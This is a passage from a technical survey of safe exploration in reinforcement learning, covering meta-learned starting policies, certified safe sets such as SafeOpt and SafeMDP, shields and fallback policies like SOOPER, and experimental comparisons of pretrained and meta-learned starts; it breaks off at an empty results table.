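A good starting policy about halves the bound, or gives the same bound in about a quarter of the steps. But any policy trained on other tasks may assign high probability to the wrong action, which makes it a worse start than an untrained policy.

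The bound is more useful for comparing starting policies than for predicting their costs. If no single step costs more than 1, B equals 4|S||A|/(1 − γ)³, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.99, a uniform start needs about 1.8 million steps before the bound falls below 100, the highest discounted cost any policy could have. The derivation also assumes exact critics, and critics are usually least accurate early in training.

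More importantly, the bound covers only π̂. CRPO picks π̂ only from policies whose estimated cost was within the tolerance, so the early policies that did the most harm can't affect the result. The inequality behind the bound allows half of the M policies to exceed the tolerance and doesn't limit by how much. The theorem doesn't imply that a start with p = 0.7 has a lower peak cost than a uniform one, though it might well have.

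Khattar and colleagues use the bound as a training objective for the starting policy. After each task, they adjust this policy to reduce its KL divergence from the policy that CRPO returned, and they adjust α in a similar way. As the number of tasks grows, the average bound falls towards a level that depends on how similar the tasks are.

However, a policy that is close to several safe policies isn't necessarily safe itself. Suppose an obstacle stands directly in front of a robot, and the best route passes it on the left in half of the tasks and on the right in the other half. The starting policy with the lowest average KL divergence gives each direction a probability of one half. If the robot chooses a new direction at every step, it zigzags roughly straight ahead and hits the obstacle.

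The theory also requires π_0 to give every action in every state some minimum probability. If π_0 never took an action that π* takes, the KL divergence would be infinite. The minimum keeps exploration possible but conflicts with safety when an action is fatal. With a minimum of 0.01 and one fatal action in every state, the robot would run at least a 1 per cent risk of a fatal mistake at every step. Khattar and colleagues list a version with no constraint violations as future work.

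### A start that is safe on every task

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a stronger guarantee: every policy during adaptation should be within the limit. They replace the usual gradient step with a formula for the adapted policy. With one constraint, it is

π_new(a | s) ∝ exp( f(s, a) + [A_r(s, a) − u·A_c(s, a)] / κ )

where f is the score that the starting policy's network gives to each action, and A_r and A_c are the advantages for reward and cost. The multiplier u comes from a short separate calculation on each task, so it doesn't have to build up over many batches. The number κ controls how far the new policy can move from the old one.

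Suppose a robot has two actions with equal scores. The first has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, and the second has −1 and −2. With κ = 1, the new policy takes the first action 88 per cent of the time when u = 0 and 12 per cent of the time when u = 1.

If the starting policy is within the limit and the settings are right, the adapted policy is also within the limit and earns at least as much reward. The next adaptation then starts from a safe policy too, and so on. Achiam and colleagues' strict update for CPO also required a safe first policy, but CPO had no way of supplying one. Xu and Zhu supply it by training the starting policy under the constraint

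J_c,p(π) ≤ d_p + δ for every task p

Unlike C-MAML, which constrains the average, this rules out a start that is safe on nine tasks and dangerous on the tenth.

The allowance δ sets the balance between safety and reward. With δ = 0, no task has a violation, but the reward guarantee is relative only to policies that stay below the cost limit by a certain margin. With a larger δ, the guarantee is relative to the best policies at the limit, but cost may exceed the limit by up to the same margin. This margin includes the factor 4γ/(1 − γ)², which is about 40,000 when γ = 0.99, so it could be very large in practice.

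A single policy that is safe on every task may have to be very cautious. If half the kitchens have the stove on the left and half have it on the right, a robot that can't tell them apart may have to stay near the door. The first batches would then be safe but contain little information about either kind of kitchen.

Xu and Zhu tested the method on three running tasks and three navigation tasks. They measured the highest cost on any test task, which is stricter than measuring the average. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports strict compliance with the constraints, training up to 70 per cent faster and testing up to 50 per cent faster. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove safety on the new task, and they show that no algorithm could learn a near-optimal policy there from substantially fewer samples than theirs.

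*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) later tested Xu and Zhu's method as a baseline on running tasks with unfamiliar speed limits, with less favourable results. The method earned more reward as it adapted but didn't reduce violations. One possible reason is that the cost limit varied from 0 to 5 during the test. The method's guarantee requires a starting policy that already meets the current limit, and a policy trained for a limit of 5 may not meet a limit of 1. Errors in the estimated advantages could also break the guarantee, because the formula uses those estimates.

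### Learning to recognise danger on other machines

Meta-learning can also prepare a safety critic, which estimates the probability of a future violation. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna et al., 2021) does this with MAML. It is meant for robots whose mechanics change, for example when a joint wears out or loses power. A fall still counts as a violation for the damaged robot, but different actions now cause it.

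MESA first meta-trains the critic on recordings from several robots or environments with different dynamics, so that it can adapt to a new one in a few updates. It then adapts the critic to the new robot with a much smaller set of recordings, and trains a recovery policy to choose actions with low estimated risk. Finally, the robot learns its task, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the critic's risk estimate for the next action is above a threshold.

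Because many of the recordings contain violations, the critic tends to start too pessimistic. Luo and colleagues consider this pessimism useful because it prevents violations at first and fades as the critic learns from the new task.

Luo and colleagues tested MESA in five simulated settings and found that it reduced violations by up to half compared with earlier methods, while performing similarly on the task. The advantage was largest for a running robot and a four-legged robot that had each lost power in one joint. On two navigation tasks, a critic trained in the ordinary way on all the recordings did nearly as well. They suggest this is because the safe actions hardly changed between those environments. If so, meta-learning would help mainly when the same action is safe on one machine and dangerous on another.

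These counts cover only the third phase. The recordings for the second phase come from the new robot itself, driven by a random policy:

| | Steps recorded on the new robot | Violations among them |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | about 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | about 200 | 36 |
| Pole balancing | 1,000 | 200 |
| Running robot with a disabled joint | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Four-legged robot with a disabled joint | 40,000 | 11,200 |

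On a physical four-legged robot, the 11,200 violations would be the sort of early harm that safe exploration is supposed to prevent. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of the data was enough for the running robot, but that would still include about 600 violations if they occurred at the same rate. Performance declined with an eighth of the data or less. The method makes most sense if accident records from the damaged robot already exist.

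### A fixed module that overrides actions

A meta-learned policy can become less safe as it learns a new task. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, therefore put some of the hazard avoidance in a second network that stays fixed while the robot learns the new task. They compare this to animal instincts, such as a rat's avoidance of a compound in carnivore urine.

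Both networks receive the same observations. The policy proposes a movement a_p, and the instinct network produces its own movement a_i and a number s between 0 and 1 for each direction. The robot then carries out

s · a_p + (1 − s) · a_i

If the policy proposes a step of 0.08 towards a hazard, and the instinct network outputs a_i = −0.06 and s = 0.25, the robot moves 0.02 − 0.045 = −0.025, slightly away from the hazard.

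The outer loop is a genetic algorithm. It keeps the best tenth of a population of 480 candidates, copies them with small random changes, and repeats. Each candidate consists of both networks' starting parameters, the policy's level of random noise and a learning rate. A candidate's score combines its reward after adaptation with a penalty of 10 for every step in a hazard *during* adaptation. This removes the weakness of MAML's objective, because a candidate can't score well by entering hazards first and improving later.

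In the test, a simulated agent in a square with four hazard zones had to find one of four goals it couldn't see. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions. The distance score is negative, and values nearer zero are better.

| Method | Hazard violations | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-learned policy with instincts | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Meta-learned policy without instincts | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Random start | 75.9 | −13.3 |
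| First method with its instincts switched off | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| First method with its policy replaced by a random one | 33.4 | −13.7 |

Meta-learning without instincts was just as safe, but only because the agent gave up on reaching the goals consistently. The instinct network gave the agent room to explore without entering the hazards. It did not fully protect the agent on its own, since a random policy with instincts still had 33 violations, a little under half as many as one without.

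The experiment is a very easy case for this approach because the four goals and the hazard locations were the same ones the genetic algorithm had used. Each generation also needed nearly four million steps (480 candidates, four goals and 2,000 steps each), so the damaging early generations have to run in a simulator. Grbic and Risi name Safety Gym, where the layout changes, as a next step.

### Adapting without updating the network

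In *in-context* reinforcement learning, the network's parameters stay fixed on the new task. The policy receives the history of its own actions, rewards and costs as an extra input, and training on many tasks teaches it to use that history. A robot that has just hit a hidden obstacle can avoid the spot on its next step, without waiting for the end of a batch. Since there is no fine-tuning, there is no new critic to train and no multiplier to build up.

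Moeini and colleagues gave this approach a cost limit. Their method, SCARED, trains a policy over a series of K episodes on each task to solve

maximise the expected total reward over all K episodes, subject to an expected cost of at most d in every episode

The constraint covers the first episode as well as the last. In this respect, it matches the definition of safe exploration better than any MAML-style objective that evaluates only the adapted policy.

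SCARED uses a single Lagrange multiplier λ for all episodes. The obvious alternative, one multiplier per episode, would fix the number of episodes in advance, and the multipliers for later episodes might get too few updates. SCARED also changes the usual rule in two ways. It penalizes the policy only for episodes that exceed the limit, so safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones, and it raises λ in proportion to the worst excess. Suppose the limit is 25 and three episodes have costs of 40, 30 and 10. If the penalty used the plain sum of differences, the third episode would offset most of the others' excess, leaving 15 + 5 − 15 = 5. SCARED instead penalizes the policy for 15 + 5 = 20 and raises λ in proportion to 15.

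The policy also receives its remaining cost budget as an input, so a person can change the limit on the new task without retraining.

Moeini and colleagues tested SCARED in a grid of 81 squares with 25 obstacles, in similar continuous worlds, and on running tasks with speed limits. In the grid, the agent sees only its own position. The obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre during training and near the edges in the test. In all the environments, reward rose and cost fell from episode to episode. Nearly all episodes stayed within the chosen cost limit, and even the highest-cost episode was usually close to it.

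These are strong results for tasks that differ from the training tasks, but they depend on a cost limit above zero. An agent that can't see obstacles has to hit some to learn where they are, so its cost is highest in the early episodes. SCARED teaches the agent to ration its collisions and learn a lot from each one, which doesn't help if the first collision is fatal.

A robot could still be careful about dangers it hasn't met if it tracked its uncertainty. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) train a safety critic on both the robot's physical state and its current belief about which task it faces. The critic estimates the probability of staying out of unsafe regions indefinitely, and the algorithm uses this estimate to filter actions and constrain policy updates. For example, if the robot is uncertain whether the floor is icy,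 the critic could give a low safety estimate for a speed that would be fine on a dry floor. The filter would then limit the robot to a slower speed until it had evidence that the floor was dry.

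## Keeping to actions already known to be safe

A robot that drives slowly until it has evidence that the floor is dry treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous until shown otherwise. Ordinary exploration, by contrast, tries unfamiliar actions because their results are unknown. The last of the four approaches applies the cautious rule without exception, so the robot may take an action only if a model or proof has shown it to be safe or a person has approved it.

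This rule is easiest to justify when a single failure is intolerable. If the limit on fatal accidents is an average of one per 100 episodes, a robot can meet it from the first episode and still have about ten accidents in 1,000 episodes. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, therefore ask for a guarantee that covers every step of learning with high probability. Such a guarantee might, for example, limit the chance of any unsafe step in the whole run to 5 per cent.

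The approaches in earlier sections rarely restrict an agent to known safe actions on their own. A constrained algorithm usually has to take some harmful actions to learn to avoid them, and a trained starting policy may become less safe as updates change it. A filter between the policy and the machine screens every action, whatever the policy has learned.

### Growing a safe set

Physicians often have to choose among many therapies, some of them new, and a bad choice can hurt the patient. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) suggest starting with therapies similar to those known to be safe and widening the range as results come in. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, does this for any choice among settings. Each setting x has an unknown value f(x), and the algorithm must avoid trying settings whose value is below a threshold h. Higher values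 are safer, unlike higher costs.

The task is hopeless without assumptions, so Sui and colleagues assume that the designer knows at least one safe setting, called the *safe seed*, and that similar settings have similar values. They make the second assumption precise with a *Lipschitz constant* L, so f changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings.

SafeOpt also uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of smooth functions. For every setting, the model gives an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near settings the algorithm has already tested. The interval μ ± √β·σ contains the true value with high probability if β is large enough. SafeOpt then repeats four steps:

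1. It tests a safe setting and updates all the intervals.
2. For each safe setting x, it takes the bottom of the interval, ℓ(x), as the worst plausible value.
3. It certifies every setting x′ for which ℓ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h for some safe x.
4. Among the certified settings, it looks for those that might have the highest value or might help to certify others. It tests the most uncertain of these next.

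Suppose a robot arm has a dial with whole-number positions from 0 to 10, and f(x) is its clearance from a glass shelf in centimetres. The threshold h is 2, L is 1 and position 3 is the safe seed. For simplicity, assume every measurement is accurate to within 0.5 cm.

| Position tested | Measured clearance | Worst plausible clearance | Positions certified from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1 to 5 |
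| 5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3 to 7 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0 to 2 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 7 only |

The robot has now certified positions 0 to 7 and cannot certify any more. Even if an exact measurement showed a clearance of 2.8 cm at position 7, the clearance at position 8 could still be as low as 1.8 cm. Positions 9 and 10 might have the largest clearance, but the robot cannot test them safely. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting it could reach safely, which may be worse than the best setting overall.

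The result depends heavily on L. If the designer had assumed L = 0.5, the first measurement would have been enough to certify every position up to 8, because 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2. The arm might then have moved to a position with a clearance of 1.8 cm. With L = 2, the first measurement would have been enough to certify only positions 2 to 4.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tests only safe settings and eventually finds one close to the best it could reach. Their proof uses β = 2B + 300γ·log³(t/δ) at test number t, where B limits how complicated f can be and γ measures how much t tests can reveal about f. With δ = 0.05, t = 100 and γ = 1, each interval extends more than 360 standard deviations either side of the estimate, which is so wide that the algorithm would hardly explore.

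Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data. One task was to recommend films without suggesting any that a user had rated below the average of all ratings. The other was to choose patterns of electrical stimulation for rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern is often painful. On both tasks, an ordinary algorithm without the safety rule soon chose options that fell below the safety threshold. SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable options and very rarely made an unsafe film recommendation.

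In tests on artificial functions, they also tried a simpler algorithm that always chose the most promising setting certified as safe. It was also very unlikely to test an unsafe value, but it sometimes got stuck because it ignored unpromising settings at the edge of the safe set, which have to be tested for the set to grow. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* applied the method to flying robots in 2015, starting from controller settings known to be safe.

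### The need for a way back

SafeOpt can jump from one certified setting to any other, but a moving robot has to travel between states. A rover may be safe on a level crater floor but unable to climb out. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore also require the algorithm to establish, before the rover enters a new state, that the rover can reach it from the current safe set and return through certified states.

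The SafeMDP algorithm picks the most uncertain state that could enlarge the safe set and sends the rover there by the shortest safe path. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe state and explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that the state each action leads to is known in advance, so the only unknown is which states are safe.

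Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation on height data from an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres. They modelled the rover on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can drive 20 metres before it gets new instructions from Earth and can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. They set the safety threshold at 25 degrees. They compared the full algorithm with versions that lacked one of its rules, and with random exploration.

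| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Full algorithm | Explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area |
| No return path required | Quickly got stuck |
| No safety threshold | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action |
| No preference for states that enlarge the safe set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| Random exploration | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

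The experiment supports the need for each rule, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, so the intervals extended only 1.4 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Under the model, a step at the edge of what the algorithm permits would have about an 8 per cent chance of breaking the threshold. The five degrees between the threshold and the rover's real limit provided a further margin. The team also had to tune the model to get both safety and good exploration, which would be harder on unmapped terrain.

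### Shields, recovery policies and human supervisors

A designer who already knows the rules of safe operation doesn't need to learn them from measurements. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write the rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One rule might be that the water in a tank never falls below one litre, and another that a valve, once opened, stays open for at least three seconds.

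The *shield* is a program computed from these rules and a rough model of the machine's surroundings. The computation treats safety as a game between the machine and its environment, and looks for the states from which the machine can always avoid breaking a rule, whatever the environment does. Suppose a car can cut its speed by one cell per step before each move. At a speed of 3, it travels 2 + 1 = 3 more cells before it stops. If a cliff is two cells away, the car can no longer avoid it. The shield therefore has to forbid any action that leads to such a state.

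The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions at each step, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it only if it is unsafe. Either way, the rules hold throughout learning, however fast the policy improves. The computation stays manageable if the rules concern only a small part of the machine's behaviour, because the rough model can leave out the rest.

The safety proof holds only if the model covers everything the real environment might do. If ice makes the car stop more slowly than the model allows for, the proof no longer applies. Somebody must also be able to define the danger, which is easier for breaking a speed limit than for being rude or breaking a fragile object that the sensors don't recognise.

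*Recovery RL* (2020) learns from recorded violations which states are likely to lead to another violation, without needing formal rules or a model of the environment. As in MESA, a separate recovery policy takes over whenever a violation seems likely, so the task policy's training can focus on reward.

The researchers compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods on six simulated tasks and on obstacle avoidance with a physical robot. Recovery RL traded off task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation and three times more efficiently on the physical robot. It still allowed violations, so this gate doesn't meet the standard of no unsafe step. According to Yang and colleagues, the gate's effectiveness depends heavily on how much of the environment the recordings cover, and recordings are often scarce where safety is critical.

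A person can also decide which actions to block. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent learn to play Atari games and block any action that would cause a catastrophe. After about four hours, a network trained to imitate the person's decisions took over. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, this prevented all of them without slowing learning. It reduced the number of more complex catastrophes but didn't eliminate them, because the agent found situations that the imitating network misjudged.

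The supervisor only needs to recognise danger in time, and doesn't have to write any rules or cost function. The main obstacle is labour. Each robot in Ray and colleagues' experiments trained for ten million steps, which would take a person about 280 hours to watch at ten steps per second. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version would require an infeasible amount of human work in harder environments.

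### SOOPER: a safe policy to fall back on

SafeOpt and SafeMDP have strong guarantees but are hard to scale to robots with many joints or camera images. Neural-network methods scale well but often fail to keep the robot safe while it learns. Wendl and colleagues designed SOOPER to combine strong guarantees with the ability to scale. Its safe seed is an entire policy, the *prior policy*, which comes from a simulator or recorded data. The prior policy may perform poorly, but it has to stay within the cost limit.

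SOOPER also learns a model that predicts the next state. In the experiments, this model is a group of neural networks that all make the same prediction, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty σ. The algorithm uses it to make a pessimistic estimate of future cost:

Q(s, a) = expected discounted sum of (c + λσ), if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the prior policy

Here λ is a weight on uncertainty, unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. An unfamiliar action therefore has a high estimated cost even if the networks predict no collision.

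Before each step, the algorithm adds this estimate to the cost of the episode so far. If the sum is below the limit d, the robot takes the learner's action; otherwise, the prior policy takes over. Suppose d is 25, the robot has already incurred 15, and discounting is negligible. The learner's action would steer the robot between two tyres. The networks predict a further cost of 4, and their disagreement adds 8. The total is 27, so the prior policy takes over. After more driving nearby, the disagreement might add only 1. The total would then be 20, and the robot could try the gap.

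The estimate assumes that the prior policy takes over right after the proposed action, so the learner can go to places that the prior policy would avoid, as long as the prior policy could still finish the episode within the limit. The prior policy plays the same role as the return path in SafeMDP.

The learner trains inside the learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without doing harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the switching rule would hand control to the prior policy. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. If the prior policy would earn 40 and a permitted route would yield 70, the learner does better by avoiding the switch. Training therefore needs no explicit constraint and no Lagrange multiplier that must build up from zero.

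The learner also earns a bonus for visiting states where σ is high. Without it, the robot might never collect the data to show that a better route is safe. SOOPER explores and learns the task at the same time, whereas earlier methods often explored first, without regard to reward, and could perform arbitrarily badly until they turned to the task.

The safety theorem covers every episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, each policy that the robot runs has an expected discounted cost of at most d. This requires several assumptions:

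- The prior policy meets the cost limit under every model that fits the initial knowledge.
- The true behaviour of the robot always lies within the model's stated uncertainty.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, with known Lipschitz constants, and the dynamics are no more complex than a known bound.
- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution, although Wendl and colleagues say that this can be relaxed.

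The theorem also requires a large λ. With γ = 0.99, four state variables and all other constants equal to 1, λ is about 300. An uncertainty of 0.01 at every step would then add almost 300 to the estimated cost of an episode, and a robot with a limit of 25 would hardly ever leave the prior policy. A practical version probably has to be less pessimistic than the theorem requires.

A second theorem bounds the *regret*, the total reward lost over N episodes compared with the best safe policy. The bound grows in proportion to Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much the robot can still learn about its environment. If Γ stayed constant, running 100 times as many episodes would cut the bound on the average loss per episode to a tenth. But if Γ grows faster than about N^(1/7), the bound no longer shows that the average loss shrinks. The proof works because a more accurate model leads to fewer unnecessary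 switches to the prior policy.

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three methods that started from the same prior policies: CRPO, a Lagrangian method, and SAILR, which, like SOOPER, hands control to a backup policy. For five simulated tasks, they had trained the prior policy with slightly wrong physics. SOOPER kept its largest cost within the limit on all five, and its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that did so. Because the starting policies were the same, the differences must come from how the methods learned and when they intervened.

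SOOPER also stayed within the cost limit on a pole-balancing task with small greyscale images as input, and on a Safety Gym navigation task with a prior policy trained on two million recorded steps. The physical race car made 60 control decisions per second, and delays in the motors and the tracking cameras made the task harder. Over five repetitions on the car, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

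These are some of the best results for safe learning on a real machine, though they come from a single task. The theorem doesn't fully cover the experiments, because nothing guarantees that the networks' predictions will differ wherever they are wrong. SOOPER also limits only the expected cost. Wendl and colleagues leave two problems to future work: limiting the probability of entering particular states, and learning without resets between episodes.

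### Where the first safe policy comes from

One objection to all these methods is that they assume part of what they are supposed to provide. A robot needs a safe seed, a set of rules or a safe policy before it can begin, and a new machine may have none of these.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the guarantee depends on this knowledge for learners that must balance several rewards within cost limits. A learner given a policy that stays strictly below every limit, along with that policy's costs, can learn with no violations, with high probability. A learner given the policy but not its costs can estimate them cautiously and still have no violations. A learner given neither must first find such a policy and incurs some violations while doing so, but their total stays below a constant however long training continues.

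Li and colleagues argue that a strictly safe policy is often available in practice. For a self-driving car, it could be a simple controller that drives slowly and prioritizes avoiding collisions. This is plausible for machines that can stop and wait, but less so for a walking robot or an aircraft, which needs skill just to stay upright or aloft. For these machines, a prior policy trained in a simulator could serve as the safe policy if it remains safe on the real machine.

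### Computing cost

Gaussian processes are also slow. The time for an update grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data makes an update take eight times as long. This is a serious limitation for a planetary rover with a small on-board computer.

Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The algorithm stores a few running totals for each square of the map and updates only the squares near a new measurement, so the time per update stays constant. It otherwise follows SafeMDP, including the safe seed, the Lipschitz constant and the return path, and has a similar safety guarantee.

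The new method was tested on a map of Mars with 40 by 40 squares, about a sixth of them too steep to be safe. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for an older method based on Gaussian processes. The new method had no safety violations, while the older one had one, and it found a policy with a higher average reward.

However, the new method needs more measurements, because it certifies new states more cautiously. Averaging over neighbours also introduces an error that more data can't remove. On a real rover, a measurement may take minutes of driving, so saving ten seconds of computing might not make up for the extra measurements. The method suits long runs better, where the cubic growth would otherwise make each update too slow.

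Both methods divide the world into a finite grid, which becomes impractical for a robot with many joints. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises earlier methods for this, and for relying on an extra critical parameter to describe how smooth the constraint is. Its method chooses tests directly from the Gaussian process. Sui and colleagues had already noted that SafeOpt can certify settings as safe from the confidence intervals alone, without L. This removes a number the designer could get wrong, but makes the method rely more on the statistical model.

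### How much caution is unavoidable

The most common complaint about safe sets is that they are too small to be useful. For example, a robot that never leaves its charging station is safe but can't do its job. Yang and colleagues ask how large the safe set could become under the best possible exploration.

They start with an *uncertain model*, which lists every next state that might follow from each action. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs from which the robot can stay safe forever, whichever of the listed outcomes occurs. Their method, SEE, alternates between two steps:

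1. It finds the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. It collects data throughout that zone and removes from the model every outcome that the data rule out.

A more accurate model allows a larger zone, which provides more data for improving the model. The process stops when neither can improve, which Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium of safe exploration. Some actions outside the zone may also be safe, but the robot can't try them without knowing more.

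They also prove that an assumption such as a Lipschitz constant is necessary. To enlarge the zone, the robot must rule out bad outcomes for some action outside it, but all its data come from actions inside it. Those data help only if actions inside and outside the zone have related effects.

SEE had no safety violations in simulation. For an object speeding up or slowing down along a line, it found the whole zone that perfect knowledge of the physics would allow. It found about 96 per cent of that zone for a simple vehicle avoiding an obstacle, but only 52 per cent for a pendulum. The method is only practical for small problems because its computing time can grow with the cube of the number of state-action pairs.

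Small differences in the assumed Lipschitz constant had drastic effects. For the object on a line, the true constant was 1.73:

| Assumed constant | Share of the largest possible zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of 16 per cent therefore stopped exploration almost at once, whereas an underestimate could make the robot certify a dangerous action as safe. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the zone is large enough, without going below the true constant. But the designer usually doesn't know that constant. Statistical methods can estimate it from recorded data, but the estimate can be too low.

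Initial knowledge had a similar effect. In the same task, SEE started with exact knowledge of the physics in a small region around the resting point. When Yang and colleagues removed this knowledge, SEE found 0.04 per cent of the largest possible zone. With exact knowledge up to one unit away in both state and action, it found 0.44 per cent. With the known states extended to two units, it found the whole zone.

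## How pretrained and meta-learned starts compare in experiments

Earlier training usually makes fine-tuning faster but doesn't reliably make it safer. Only a few experiments have fine-tuned different starting policies with the same algorithm. In these, ordinary pretraining often led to higher costs during fine-tuning, while starting policies meta-learned under a cost limit did better on average.

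A robot that learns faster spends fewer episodes above the limit, so speed is easily confused with safety. Suppose a policy fine-tuned from a random start exceeds the limit by 10 per episode for 20 iterations, so the overshoots add up to 200. A policy from another start that exceeds it by 10 for only five iterations has a total of 50, purely because it learns faster. A third policy that exceeds it by 60 for five iterations learns just as fast as the second, but its total is 300 and its peak is much higher.

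Reward matters too, since a robot that never learns the task may cause little harm. For example, Grbic and Risi's meta-learned policy without instincts had almost no violations but had largely stopped pursuing the goals.

### Four starts on 106 layouts

The most direct comparison comes from Daaboul and colleagues, who used the same 106 layouts as in their test of C-MAML's second constraint. The ten hazards and ten vases usually blocked the direct line from the robot to its goal, and each layout counted as a separate task. The researchers fine-tuned four starting policies for ten iterations, using TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier and a cost limit of 5:

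- The random start had no training.
- The pretrained start had already trained with the same constrained algorithm.
- The MAML start came from meta-learning on reward alone.
- The C-MAML start came from meta-learning with cost limits in both loops.

On average across the layouts, the C-MAML start learned faster than the random one and kept its cost close to the limit. The pretrained and MAML starts also adapted quickly, but their costs were higher.

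A second version used CPO for pretraining, C-MAML's inner loop and fine-tuning, with a cost limit of 10. The pattern was the same, and the C-MAML start stayed within the limit. CPO recomputes the weight on cost at every update, so a multiplier that starts too low can't fully explain the other starts' higher costs.

Daaboul and colleagues attribute those costs to a lack of safety considerations. This makes sense for MAML, which ignored cost, but the pretrained policy had trained under a constraint. They report only that they had optimised it earlier with TRPO-Lagrangian, not on which layouts or for how long. If it had trained on a single layout, it might have learned a route that leads through hazards on the others.

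The C-MAML start also had an advantage because it was meta-trained on the same 106 layouts. The experiment therefore measures how well it readapts to familiar layouts and doesn't show how safely it would learn new ones. It is also unclear whether C-MAML's cost critic and multiplier carried over to fine-tuning along with its policy. If they did, some of the benefit may come from them.

### Costs on two of the layouts

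For two randomly chosen layouts, Daaboul and colleagues give the average cost and reward of each batch, from before the first update to after the tenth, but leave out the MAML start. The sums below add up each batch's excess cost over the limit of 5.

| Layout | Start | Cost in first batch | Largest cost | Sum of overshoots | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | Random | 5.7 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 0.37 |
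| 122 | Pretrained | 7.3 | 14.7 | 21.8 | 2.39 |
| 122 | C-MAML | 2.9 | 6.0 | 2.9 | 2.70 |
| 233 | Random | 1.8 | 12.2 | 7.2 | 0.53 |
| 233 | Pretrained | 45.6 | 60.0 | 433.1 | 0.06 |
| 233 | C-MAML | 9.9 | 31.2 | 99.7 | 2.10 |

On layout 122, the pretrained robot earned a high reward from the first batch, but its total overshoot was almost as large as that of the random start. The C-MAML start had about an eighth of that total and finished with the highest reward.

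On layout 233, the pretrained start was unsafe and slow to learn, with a cost that never fell below 34 and a reward that stayed near zero. The C-MAML start learned the task, but its cost exceeded the limit in 10 of its 11 batches. The random start was the safest, with no cost from the third batch onwards. But its reward fell as low as −1.6, probably because the robot was moving away from the goal. The reward then recovered to 0.53, about a quarter of what the C-MAML start earned.

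From the random start, cost peaked after the third update on layout 122 and after the first update on layout 233, rather than in the first batch. This fits the earlier point that an untrained robot can be fairly harmless until it starts to learn.

These figures are probably noisy. On layout 122, the random start earned a reward of 2.1 in its first batch, nearly as much as the trained policies, but almost nothing after one update. An untrained policy would rarely do so well except by luck.

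Daaboul and colleagues also tried an easier set of 107 layouts with nine hazards, one vase and a cost limit of 0.75. The random start's cost rose sharply once the robot began to explore. The C-MAML start adapted fastest, but its average cost took ten updates to fall to the limit, so it seems to have been above the limit for most of fine-tuning. The pretrained start's cost fell too, but its reward stopped improving after the first update.

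*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies* (2020) offers a possible explanation for such stalls. A pretrained policy chooses its actions with little randomness, so it hardly explores. In that study, an agent that simply continued from a pretrained policy earned less reward when the cost limit changed.

### Similar and dissimilar tasks

Khattar and colleagues compared starting policies for CRPO, the algorithm that switches between raising reward and lowering cost. They ran each start ten times on a new task in four simulated environments:

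- In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid of 16 squares and incurs a cost for falling into a hole.
- Acrobot is a two-link arm that has to swing its end up to a certain height. Each link has a direction in which it must not swing.
- Half-Cheetah is a running robot that has to match a target speed while keeping its head near a set height.
- Humanoid is a two-legged robot that has to walk in a given direction while keeping its arms at certain angles.

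The pretrained start was a policy that CRPO had learned on one other task. Two other starts were averages of policies from earlier tasks, one computed all at once and the other updated as each task arrived. In Frozen Lake, the Meta-SRL start was also an average, but it gave each policy more weight in the squares that policy had visited often.

Khattar and colleagues repeated the comparison with similar and dissimilar tasks. In Frozen Lake, for example, the similar grids differed from the first grid by a single square. In Half-Cheetah, target speeds ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 metres per second for similar tasks and from 0 to 1 for dissimilar ones. The table shows the pretrained start's results.

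| Environment | Similar tasks | Dissimilar tasks |
|---|---|---|
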